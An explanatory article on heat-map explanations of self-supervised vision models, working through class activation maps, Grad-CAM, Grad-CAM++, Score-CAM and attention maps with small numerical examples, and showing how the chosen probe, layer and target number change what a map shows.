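# Class activation maps and attention maps as explanations of self-supervised vision models

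## Self-supervised vision models and what a heat map is meant to explain

A self-supervised vision model is a neural network that learns from images without human labels such as "dog" or "lorry". Engineers train it on a task they can build from the images alone, usually some version of matching two altered copies of the same picture. They then freeze the network and reuse it as the backbone of other systems, such as those for classification or image search. For each image, the backbone outputs an embedding, a single vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

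People often use heat maps to find out what a self-supervised vision model relies on. A heat map colours each region of an image by its supposed importance to the model. Two large families are class activation maps and attention maps. Class activation maps add up a network's internal feature maps, each weighted by its importance to a class. Attention maps display or combine the weights with which a transformer mixes information from different parts of an image. When a heat map highlights a dog, the highlighting can mean that the map marks where the dog is or that the model's output depends on the dog, and one doesn't imply the other.

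### From pixels to an embedding

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid whose numbers are high where the filter's pattern appears. Later layers slide their filters across the maps of earlier layers, so they detect more complex patterns, and their grids are coarser. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging the 49 cells of each map gives one number per map, and these 2,048 numbers make up the embedding. Before the averaging, each cell still corresponds to a rough location in the image, which is why class activation maps usually start from the last feature maps.

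A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares. The models in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) use squares measuring 16 or 8 pixels a side, which divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 or 784 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and the network adds information about the patch's position. The network also adds an extra vector, the class token, to the sequence. Its name comes from supervised models, where a classifier takes it as input, but in a self-supervised model it has no link to any class. It gathers information from the patches, and its value after the last layer serves as the image's embedding.

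The gathering happens by attention. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token with a learned matrix. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, write the step for the class token as follows:

a = softmax(q·k₁, …, q·kₙ)

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here q is the class token's query, and the keys k and values v come from all the tokens, including the class token. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. If three tokens give products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output o is the average of their values in those proportions. (Many implementations first divide the products by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided.) Because the weights sum to one, more attention to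 one patch means less for the others, as *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) points out. A high weight is therefore high only relative to the rest of the image, and even a photograph of a nearly blank wall has a brightest patch in its attention map.

Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The small transformer of Caron and colleagues has 12 layers of 6 heads, so a single image gives 72 sets of weights from the class token to the patches. The base model has 12 heads per layer and gives 144. Anyone who shows a single attention map has picked a layer and either picked a head or averaged over the heads.

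After the attention step, a skip connection adds the token's old value to o, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The class token therefore reaches the last layer with information from earlier layers, which the last-layer attention weights don't show. The patch tokens mix too. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a transformer design for medical images, builds on the observation that a final patch token may hold information from other patches as well as its own, so the token at a boat's bow may hold information about the far shore. Reading last-layer attention weights as a map of importance assumes that the embedding is a weighted average of patch features, each of which still describes its own patch. Lappe and Giese call the averaging part the patch integration assumption and find that it fails in large models.

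### How MoCo v3 and DINO learn without labels

MoCo v3, which Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced, learns by contrast. The training program takes two random crops of every image and alters each of them at random. One encoder turns a crop into a query vector q, and a second encoder turns the other crop into a key vector k⁺. (These queries and keys stand for whole images and have nothing to do with the ones inside an attention layer. The vocabulary is unlucky.) Keys from the other images in the batch serve as negatives, k⁻, and the loss for one query is

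−log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ]

where τ, set to 0.2, controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right answer. With the default batch of 4,096 images, the query has to match one right key among 4,096. The gradient updates only the query encoder. The key encoder follows as a slow moving average of it, which makes it a "momentum encoder", and the two crops swap roles so that each serves as query and as key. The loss works on the output of a few extra layers attached to the class token; the backbone's own output is the class token itself. A linear classifier on the frozen base-size transformer reaches 76.7% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the embedding holds plenty of class information that nobody put a name to.

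DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, trains without negative examples. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. The method is called self-distillation because the teacher is a moving average of past students. Each image is cut into two large crops and several small ones. The student processes all of them, the teacher processes only the large ones, and the student must match the teacher's output for a different crop. Given a small crop of a dog's ear, for example, the student has to produce the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the dog. Both outputs are probability distributions over K dimensions, and the loss is the cross-entropy between them. Training can collapse if both networks give the same output for every image, since they then agree perfectly. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent this. Centring subtracts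 a running average so that no single dimension dominates, and sharpening uses a low softmax temperature so that the distribution doesn't become uniform. The K dimensions have no assigned meaning, although the outputs look like class probabilities, and downstream users work with the backbone's output instead. DINO became famous because the attention maps of its class token trace objects well.

DINOv2 extended this line of work to a large curated collection of images. According to Scardecchia's *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), on most benchmarks DINOv2 outperformed models trained with captions. DINOv3 adds Gram anchoring, a constraint that preserves the similarities between patch tokens. According to *RoMa-Ω* (2026), these similarities can become unreliable even while the representation of the whole image improves.

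### Four things a heat map can explain

Heat-map methods were developed for classifiers. The user picks a class, and the method finds the regions that raise its score, by measuring either how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly (a gradient) or how far it falls when a region is blurred (a perturbation). Both approaches need a single number to explain, but a self-supervised model outputs an embedding of, for example, 384, 768 or 2,048 numbers. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that a doctor knows what it means when a model outputs the probability of death with and without treatment, but the axes of an embedding correspond to no quantity the user knows. A heat map for a single coordinate would therefore show which regions affect a number that the user can't interpret.

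Someone has to choose a function that reduces the model's behaviour to a single number. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) call this function the explanation target function in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*. The four main choices are a probe's logit, the similarity of two images, a nearest-neighbour decision, and the embedding itself. The choice can change the heat map even when the backbone, image and heat-map method stay the same.

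The usual choice is the logit of a probe, a small classifier that someone trains with labels on top of the frozen backbone. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, follow this recipe to compare backbones from different training schemes. For a linear probe the logit of class c is

y_c = w_c·z + b_c

with z the embedding, w_c the weights that the probe has learned for the class and b_c a constant. The heat-map method differentiates y_c with respect to pixels, feature maps or tokens, or else tracks y_c while regions disappear. Gairola and colleagues argue that the result still reflects the backbone, because a linear probe only adds up backbone features. That is right as far as it goes, but the weights in the sum come from the labels, and the same paper shows that retraining the probe alone can change the map a great deal. What the map explains is the backbone and probe together.

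Image search suggests a different number, the similarity of two embeddings, typically the cosine of the angle between them. No labels are necessary, only a second image. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (2020) differentiates similarity scores with respect to convolutional feature maps. For perturbation, *Why do These Match?* (2019) considers blanking out parts of one image while the other stays fixed, or altering both at once. Holding one fixed shows which parts of this picture make it resemble that one. Altering both can also catch pairs, such as a wheel here that matters only because of a wheel there. Stylianou (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, instead splits the similarity into the contribution of each location. In a network that averages its last feature maps the bookkeeping is simple: the embedding is an average over cells, so its dot product with another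 embedding is an average of per-cell dot products, and each cell's share is exact. (Exact at the level of cells. Each cell draws on a wide area of pixels.)

The second image can also be a group of images. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, average the embeddings of a few examples, such as ten pictures of dogs, into a concept vector and differentiate its dot product with the embedding of a new image. Lin and colleagues use the average similarity to a chosen set of images minus the average similarity to a contrasting set, the foil. This lets a user look for what makes an X-ray resemble the abnormal cases rather than the normal ones. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, first shift the two embeddings along directions that represent concepts.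 They then use the change in similarity to measure the importance of each concept. These concepts can cover texture or colour as well as location.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the embeddings of labelled images and lets the closest ones vote on the class of a new image. With DINO's small transformer, this reaches 74.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.0% for a linear probe. In the weighted version described in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), a softmax with temperature 0.07 converts similarities into votes, so a neighbour whose cosine similarity is 0.07 higher counts about 2.7 times as much. A heat map then has to explain the total vote for a class, which has a gradient as long as the set of neighbours doesn't change. An unweighted count has no useful gradient, because a small change to a pixel almost always leaves it the same. But if there are two classes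 and the number of neighbours k is odd, one class wins exactly when its q-th closest example, with q = (k + 1)/2, is nearer than the q-th closest example of the other. With five neighbours, the decision depends on the third-closest example of each class, and the difference between those two distances is a smooth quantity. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) uses this fact to trace the decision back, layer by layer, to the input features, spreading the credit over a band of neighbours around the q-th.

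Some of a nearest-neighbour classifier's errors come from the neighbours' labels, which a heat map of the query image can't show. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) shows four images that were misclassified using DINOv2 features and five ImageNet neighbours. The neighbours all look reasonable, but some of them have questionable labels.

It is also possible to explain the embedding itself, with no probe, no second image and no labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar take the embedding f(x) of the original image, hold it fixed, and use its inner product with the embedding of an altered copy:

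g(x′) = f(x)·f(x′)

A region matters if removing it lowers g. When the underlying method produces scores that sum to the model's output minus a baseline, the scores here sum to the squared length of the embedding minus a baseline. The map then fully accounts for that difference, though the quantity is rather abstract. RELAX, an earlier method, uses the cosine instead of the inner product. An image's cosine similarity to itself is 1, the maximum, where the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives an empty map and the method has to remove pieces of the image. Lin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that a region may score highly because it keeps the embedding away from meaningless parts of the space that no real photograph occupies. They use the foil for this reason.

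A raw attention map belongs to none of these. Computing it involves no differentiation or perturbation, and as Brocki and colleagues point out, it does not reflect how a classifier later uses the embedding. People mostly read it as an explanation of the embedding, which again depends on the patch integration assumption.

### Faithfulness, localisation, plausibility

A heat map is faithful if its scores match what the chosen number depends on. It localises well if the scores fall on the labelled object, and it is plausible if a person finds it convincing. These three properties are easy to confuse because they agree on most photographs of a single large object.

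Suppose a probe gives a photograph of a boat a "boat" logit of 10. Blurring the water lowers the logit to 3, blurring the boat lowers it only to 8, and blurring the sky lowers it to 9. The probe relies mainly on the water, which is a useful cue if most boats in its training photographs were afloat. If we assume for simplicity that the three effects add up, a faithful map puts 70% of its score on the water, 20% on the boat and 10% on the sky. This map locates the boat poorly, so a viewer might conclude that the heat-map method had failed. Most viewers would prefer a map that outlined only the hull, which would locate the boat perfectly but misrepresent what the probe relies on. Someone who trusted that map would not expect the probe to give a much lower logit to a boat on a trailer.

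### How four tests score a map

Pixel deletion is meant to measure a heat map's faithfulness. The tester ranks the pixels by their heat-map score, removes them step by step, usually by replacing them with pixels from a blurred copy, and plots the number being explained after each step. If the most important pixels are removed first, a good map makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. If the least important are removed first, the curve should stay level for as long as possible. Brocki and colleagues run both orders and measure the area between the two curves. Lin and colleagues pair deletion with insertion, which starts from the blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the insertion curve is better.

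The result depends on which number the tester records. Lin and colleagues compared maps for an image's similarity to itself with maps for their contrastive target, and scored both by the probability that a linear classifier gave to the class of the chosen image set. On SimCLR, another contrastive model, with Integrated Gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image), the contrastive target raised the insertion score from 0.362 to 0.422 and improved deletion from 0.136 to 0.119. On SimSiam, a model trained without negatives on the small images of CIFAR-10, deletion improved but insertion fell from 0.403 to 0.386. This scoring favours a target that already includes the class, so a map of self-similarity may score worse even if it represents self-similarity faithfully.

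The other three tests require the object's location to be labelled. In the pointing game, the tester finds the highest point of the heat map and counts a hit if it lies on the labelled object. The boat map above would count as a miss. The score is the share of hits over many images.

The energy pointing game uses the whole map. It divides the sum of the positive scores inside the object's bounding box by the sum of all positive scores in the image, and ignores negative scores, which represent evidence against the class. If the box contained only the boat, the faithful boat map would score 20%. A map of one uniform colour scores the share of the image that the box covers, so even an uninformative map scores well when the object is large.

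In the grid pointing game, the tester pastes photographs of different classes into one grid, often two by two, and makes a separate heat map for each class's logit. Each map's score is the fraction of its positive contributions that falls in the cell with that class's photograph. Gairola and colleagues count this test as evidence of correctness as well as localisation, because the tester built the image and knows roughly where the evidence for each class must be. The boat map scores higher here than in the energy version, since water and boat share a cell and both count as right. Maps that ignore the class score poorly. If all four logits in a two-by-two grid produce the same map, its shares in the four cells sum to one, so the average score is 25% however well the map outlines the objects.

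## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The logit of a linear probe is a sum, and a class activation map shows each term at the place in the image it comes from. This is exact when the probe's input is the average of the last feature maps, as it is on a ResNet-50 backbone. Grad-CAM replaces the probe's weights with gradients, which extends the method to other networks, including the vision transformers of MoCo v3 and DINO. However, the gradients in those transformers contain attention weights, and this information is lost when Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

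### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation maps for networks that end in average pooling and a linear classifier. Let f_i be the feature vector at location i, which lists the values of all the last feature maps in that cell. For ResNet-50 it has 2,048 entries, and there are N = 49 locations. The embedding z is the average of these vectors, so the logit of class c is

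y_c = w_c·z + b_c = w_c·(f₁ + … + f_N)/N + b_c

The weights can move inside the bracket:

y_c = (w_c·f₁ + … + w_c·f_N)/N + b_c

The class activation map assigns each location its own term:

M_c(i) = w_c·f_i

The mean of the map is therefore y_c − b_c, the logit up to the bias. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, so in their notation the map's sum equals the logit. The picture is the same.)

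Suppose an image has two locations, with feature vectors (4,0) at the first and (0,2) at the second, and the class weight is (1,0). The map is (4,0), since 1·4 + 0·0 = 4 and 1·0 + 0·2 = 0. The embedding is the average of the two feature vectors, (2,1), so the logit without its bias is 2, which is also the mean of the map's values. The map is class-specific, so a class with weight (0,1) gets (0,2) instead. A class with weight (1,−1) gets (4,−2), where the negative value means that the second location lowers the class's logit.

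In this architecture the map is faithful in an exact sense, because setting the features of cell i to zero just before the averaging would lower the logit by M_c(i)/N. The same decomposition splits the similarity of two images into shares for each location, with the second image's embedding in place of the class weight. In both cases, the shares are exact for cells but not for pixels. The map also depends on whatever determined w_c, including the loss used to train the probe.

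Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so no single weight linked a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers from three standard convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. They added a convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear classifier, then trained the networks further. The change lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases. They also trained a linear classifier for a new dataset on a finished network's pooled features and used the classifier's weights to make maps, as people now do with self-supervised backbones. For the action "brushing teeth", the map highlighted the toothbrush and not the person, although the backbone had learned only to recognise objects.

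How much of an object the map covers depends partly on the pooling used in training. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling encourages the network to respond to every distinctive part of the object, because each low value pulls the average down, whereas one distinctive part is enough with maximum pooling. Their two versions of GoogLeNet classified images about equally well, but localization with boxes drawn from the maps failed in 43.0% of images with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling. An image counted as a failure if none of five guesses had both the right class and a good box.

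### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a map for networks without this convenient ending. They replaced the classifier's weights with the average gradient of the logit over all locations:

α_c = (∂y_c/∂f₁ + … + ∂y_c/∂f_N)/N

L_c(i) = max(0, α_c·f_i)

The vector α_c holds one weight for each feature map. The maximum, usually called a ReLU, sets negative values to zero.

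When a linear probe reads the average of the features, f_i affects the logit only through its 1/N share of that average. The gradient is then w_c/N at every location, α_c is also w_c/N, and

L_c(i) = max(0, M_c(i))/N

So Grad-CAM gives the original map divided by N, with negative values set to zero. In the two-location example, both gradients are (0.5,0) and the map is (2,0), which looks the same as (4,0) after the software scales each map to its own maximum.

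Removing the negative values does change what the map can explain. For the class with weight (1,−1), Grad-CAM again gives (2,0), although the second location lowers this logit from 2 to 1. Two classes with different logits and different evidence now have the same picture. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the step by arguing that negative regions probably belong to other classes, and they support it with a localisation test: without the ReLU, the share of images in which the top guess had a wrong class or a poor box rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. That is a good reason to clip a map meant for finding objects. It is a poor reason if the map is meant to show what the logit depends on, since evidence against the class is part of that. (A user who wants the negative evidence can reverse the sign of the gradients, and Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation.)

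In the same set of tests, taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error slightly, to 58.2%, even though the maps looked a bit worse. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test can rarely penalise a map for highlighting the wrong one.

Grad-CAM can use any differentiable number in place of the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues use the log probability of a caption and the score of an answer to a question about an image. When a model was asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. For a self-supervised model, the number can be the similarity of two embeddings. But when the layers after the feature maps are not linear, α_c describes only how the number responds to small changes, and Grad-CAM still applies one weight per feature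 map across the whole image.

Grad-CAM maps can reveal what a classifier relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network often mistook female doctors for nurses. After the researchers balanced the training pictures by gender, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead. A map that outlined the whole person would have localised better but would not have revealed the network's reliance on faces and hairstyles.

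### How Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM choose the weights

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) changes how Grad-CAM averages gradients. It gives an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to patterns covering 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 where a pattern is present and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern almost disappears, although each of its cells matters as much as any other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think this is why Grad-CAM often highlights only one of several dogs, or only part of a snake. Their method uses only positive gradients and weights each one separately before adding them up. In the example, dividing by the number of active cells instead of 80 gives all three maps a weight of 1.

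For real networks they derive the weighting from higher derivatives of the exponential of the logit. If g is the gradient of the logit with respect to feature k at one location, and the layers after the feature maps contain only linear operations and ReLUs, the coefficient there is

1 / (2 + g·S_k)

where S_k is the sum of feature map k over all locations. With average pooling and a linear probe, g is the same everywhere, so the coefficient is too. Grad-CAM++ then favours no location over another. It only turns down feature maps that already contribute a lot and drops those that count against the class. On a ResNet-50 backbone with a linear probe, the problem of the small pattern doesn't arise in the first place, because Grad-CAM's weight is w_c/N however many cells the pattern covers.

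Chattopadhyay and colleagues also showed 13 people the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 images and asked which map better described the object. Grad-CAM++ received about 110 of the 250 points and Grad-CAM 56, and the rest went to "same". This tests how plausible the maps look to people, although the paper presents it as a measure of trust in the model. The participants saw the image and the class name, and neither shows what the network used.

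In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) weight feature maps without using gradients. They argue that gradients can be noisy or vanish, and that a feature map with a large gradient weight may contribute little to the class score. In their example, the feature map covering an animal's head had the highest Grad-CAM weight of the three shown, yet keeping only the region it highlighted raised the class score the least. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the highlighted region stays visible. The network then processes the masked image, and the feature map's importance is the resulting class score minus the score of a baseline image. A softmax over these importance values produces the weights.

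Because softmax outputs are always positive, every feature map gets a positive weight, even if its feature is irrelevant to the class or counts against it. In the two-location example, if masking a location removes its features completely, the first feature map keeps the first location and gives a logit of 2, and the second keeps the second location and gives 0. The softmax turns these logits into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the map is about (3.5, 0.2). The second location gets a small positive score although its feature doesn't affect the class logit. Wang and colleagues keep the softmax because it separates classes better. Without it, the map for "tiger cat" in a picture of a dog and a cat highlighted both animals.

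Score-CAM needs one forward pass per feature map (2,048 for ResNet-50), while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass. However, Score-CAM can explain a number that has no useful gradient, such as the unweighted vote of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Other variants, including Eigen-CAM and LaFAM, don't use class weights.

### Applying Grad-CAM to MoCo v3 and DINO transformers

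A vision transformer has no feature maps in the convolutional sense, but its patch tokens can stand in for them. The procedure is the same for MoCo v3 and DINO. For a base-size model with patches of 16 pixels a side, it runs as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the class token of the frozen backbone and choose a class. The probe's logit for that class is the number to explain.
2. Choose a layer and store its tokens while the network processes the image. There are 197 of them, one class token and 196 patch tokens, each with 768 entries.
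3. Drop the class token, which has no location, and arrange the patch tokens in a grid of 14 by 14. Each of the 768 entries now gives one feature map.
4. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to the stored patch tokens and average it over the 196 positions. This gives 768 weights.
5. At each position, multiply the token's entries by the weights and add them up. Set negative results to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

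Step 1 uses the logit, whose gradient concerns only the remote control. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a guide for the open-source library pytorch_grad_cam, points out that the softmax makes classes compete. The gradient of a probability would therefore mix evidence for the remote control with evidence against the cat.

The method produces a blank map if step 2 uses the last layer, which is the obvious choice. After the last attention step, each token goes through the feed-forward network and the final normalisation separately. Since the probe reads only the class token, changing a final patch token doesn't change the logit. The gradients for the final patch tokens are therefore all zero, which makes the weights and the map zero too. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a documentation page for another software package, MMPretrain, warns users about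 this. Cheng (2025) attributes the problem to the missing pooling step, which also leaves the other tokens of the last layer untrained. The same applies to MoCo v3, whose loss uses only the class token.

A probe on the average of the final patch tokens avoids this problem. The gradient at each token is w_c/N, so Grad-CAM again becomes the original class activation map with its negative values set to zero. The Swin transformer has no class token and classifies from the average of its patch tokens by default.

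For a class-token probe, the user has to pick a layer where the patch tokens can still influence the class token. This influence last occurs in the attention step of the final block, which computes queries, keys and values from the block's normalised input tokens. MMPretrain's example for a 12-layer transformer therefore uses the output of this normalisation, named "layers.11.ln1", where the patch tokens still have gradients.

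The pytorch_grad_cam guide's recipe for vision transformers uses the output of the second-to-last block, which is the same tokens just before normalisation. The gradients are non-zero there too, but the maps can differ. Normalisation gives all tokens the same spread of values, up to a learned rescaling of each entry. Before normalisation, a token with unusually large entries can dominate the map through its size alone.

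Published descriptions don't always make the choice clear. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares heat-map methods across eight networks and describes its Grad-CAM for transformers as using the patch tokens "from the final encoder block". If the classifier reads only the class token, these can't be the patch tokens that the block outputs.

### What averaging the gradients discards

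In a convolutional network with average pooling, the gradient is identical at every location, so nothing is lost by averaging. In a transformer it varies with the attention weights. Let u_i be patch token i after the last block's input normalisation, and consider a single head. The head's output for the class token is

o = Σ a_i v_i, with v_i = W u_i

where W is the learned matrix that produces the values, and the sum also includes the class token. Let p be the gradient of the logit with respect to o. All later steps, including the feed-forward network and the probe, are contained in p, which is the same whichever token one asks about. If the attention weights stay fixed and only the values change, then

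∂y_c/∂u_i = a_i Wᵀp = a_i r, with r = Wᵀp

The gradient at token i thus points in the same direction r for every token, and its length is proportional to the attention weight a_i. A token that the class token ignores has almost no gradient. Grad-CAM now averages over the N patch tokens:

α_c = r·(a₁ + … + a_N)/N

L_c(i) = max(0, r·u_i)·(a₁ + … + a_N)/N

The individual weight a_i does not appear in the map. Only the total attention to all patches remains, and it multiplies every location equally, so rescaling the map removes it. By contrast, token i contributes a_i(r·u_i) to the logit along this path, to a first approximation.

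Let the tokens be (4,0) and (0,2), as in the two-location example, with r = (1,1) and attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The locations contribute 0.1·4 = 0.4 and 0.9·2 = 1.8 to the logit, so it depends mostly on the second. But Grad-CAM gives (2,1), marking the first location as twice as important. Its map shows what each location would contribute if the class token attended to both equally.

With several heads, each head has its own r and attention weights. Grad-CAM weights each head's r by the total attention that head gives to the patches, so a head that attends mostly to the class token contributes little. Grad-CAM still discards how each head distributes its attention among the patches.

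The derivation leaves out the keys. Changing a patch token also changes its key, and with it the attention weights. Along this second path the gradient at token i is

a_i (p·v_i − p·o)

times a vector that is the same for all tokens. These factors add up to zero over all tokens, because the attention weights sum to one and o is the weighted average of the values. Averaging over the patches alone leaves only the term for the missing class token, with its sign reversed. Unless the class token attends strongly to itself, the keys barely affect Grad-CAM's weights.

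Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the class token and the softmax in the attention step, which break the linear relation between feature maps and logit that Grad-CAM relies on. If the attention weights are held fixed, the relation along the value path is still linear, but it has a different coefficient at each location. Multiplying each token by its own gradient before any averaging would preserve that coefficient. LayerCAM, which MMPretrain also offers, does something close to this by weighting the features at each position by the positive gradients there. In the example, LayerCAM gives (0.4, 1.8).

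### The grid and the choice of layer

Each of the 49 cells in a ResNet-50 map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, and each cell in a transformer's map covers one patch. The smooth blobs in published figures come from interpolation between these few values, so an edge in the map is weak evidence of an edge in the image. The problem is worst for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, and they suggest that the 14-by-14 grid is one reason their method missed bicycles.

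A finer grid generally helps localisation. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet so that its grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. Measured over five guesses, the localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attribute the better localisation to the finer grid, though they had also added a layer and trained the network further.

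Selvaraju and colleagues get finer detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that traces modified gradients back to individual pixels. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows details such as stripes and whiskers. But guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog", so the fine detail is hardly class-specific, and the Grad-CAM map determines which region is shown.

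Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps get steadily worse at earlier layers of a convolutional network, even though those layers have finer grids, because early features describe local patterns such as edges, whose relevance to the class depends on all the later layers. Gairola and colleagues mention the same weakness as a possible drawback of multi-layer probes, which put more computation between the backbone's features and the logit.

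Moving to an earlier layer of a standard vision transformer changes how the tokens relate to the image and to the logit, but it doesn't increase resolution, because the grid has the same size in every layer. At the input of the twelfth block, a patch token can affect the class token only through one attention step, but it already contains information from other patches after eleven blocks of mixing. At the input of the sixth block, the token has mixed less with its neighbours, but it also influences the logit through other patch tokens in the later blocks. Grad-CAM summarises all those paths with a single set of 768 weights, shared across every position. Neither layer is correct for all purposes. If a user tries several layers and keeps the one that outlines the dog best, the outline is not evidence that the probe relied on the dog, because the user chose the layer for its localisation.

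## How the classifier trained on top changes the heat map

A heat map depends on the probe as well as on the layer and the method. Two probes on the same frozen backbone can give every image the same class probabilities and still produce maps that peak in different places. Gairola and colleagues kept the backbone fixed, varied only how they trained the probe, and found that changing the training loss alone could raise a map's localisation score by 40 percentage points.

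### Why the map belongs to the backbone and the probe together

A class activation map combines feature vectors f_i from the backbone with class weights w_c from the probe. When the probe is linear, several other methods depend on it in the same way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, passes the logit back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The LRP map for a class is a sum of the maps for the individual backbone features, weighted by the probe's weights.

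The heat map depends on the probe's weights as well as the backbone's features. Suppose a backbone has one feature that responds to dogs and another that responds to grass, each in exactly the right place. If the probe's weights for "dog" are (1,0), the map highlights only the dog, but changing them to (1,1) adds the grass. The backbone hasn't changed, so the grass in the second map is not evidence of a fault in the backbone. Gairola and colleagues, however, take such a map as a direct reflection of the backbone's own interpretability.

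### Equivalent probes with different maps

Researchers usually train linear probes with softmax cross-entropy. For an image whose true class is t, the loss is

−log [ exp(y_t) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(y_C)) ]

where C is the number of classes. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The number can even differ from image to image. A probe can therefore add one vector d to the weights of every class without any effect on its loss or its predictions: each logit w_c·z becomes w_c·z + d·z, and d·z is the same for all classes.

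The class activation map does change:

(w_c + d)·f_i = M_c(i) + d·f_i

In the earlier two-location example, the feature vectors are (4,0) and (0,2), and the embedding is (2,1). If class A has weights (1,0) and class B has weights (0,1), with no biases, the logits are 2 and 1, and the map for A is (4,0). Adding (0,3) to both sets of weights changes them to (1,3) and (0,4) and raises the logits to 5 and 4. The logits still differ by 1, so the probability of A is still 73%. But the map for A is now (4,6), so its peak has moved from the first location to the second.

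Both maps are exact for their own logit, but only the original map is a good guide to the classification. If we set the features at the second location to zero, the probability of A rises from 73% to 88% with either probe, so that location is evidence against A. Someone who read (4,6) as the reasons for choosing A over B would mistake the second location for the strongest evidence in favour of A. A map of the difference between the two logits avoids this problem because d cancels, which gives (4,−2) for both probes. However, the user has to name the class with which A is compared.

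Gairola and colleagues built such a pair of equivalent probes for a real network and used LRP to explain the class "bighorn", a wild sheep. The grid pointing game measures how much of a map's positive score falls on the photograph of the right class. One probe's map scored 65.7% and the other's 11.9%. A uniform map would score 25% on a two-by-two grid.

### What binary cross-entropy changes

Binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. It turns each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y)), and adds up the losses:

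−log σ(y_t) − Σ log(1 − σ(y_c)), with the sum over all classes c other than t

The binary loss penalizes raising every logit by the same amount, because the logits of absent classes should be low. If A is the true class in the example, the binary loss is 1.44 with the original weights and 4.02 after adding (0,3). The softmax loss is 0.31 in both cases. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so a common increase lowers one term of the binary loss and raises the other 999.

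Gairola and colleagues offer the shift as a hypothesis for why softmax probes gave scattered maps. The equivalent probes prove that the loss permits a bad map, which is less than proving that training produces one. In fact, plain gradient descent doesn't drift in this direction. The softmax gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − 1)z if c is the true class and p_c z otherwise, where p_c is the predicted probability. These gradients add up to zero over all classes, so the sum of the class weights stays where it started. (Weight decay shrinks it, and optimisers that rescale each gradient separately can change it.)

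Softmax training does little to keep a probe's positive scores class-specific. If the class weights sum to zero, the 1,000 class scores at each location also sum to zero. A patch of dog fur with negative scores for hundreds of vehicle and building classes must then have positive scores for other classes, perhaps including "sofa". The classification is still correct as long as "dog" gets a higher score, but the map for "sofa" has a positive score on a dog, which counts as a mistake in the grid pointing game. Training a binary probe pushes the "sofa" logit itself below zero on a photograph of a dog, which encourages small or negative "sofa" scores there.

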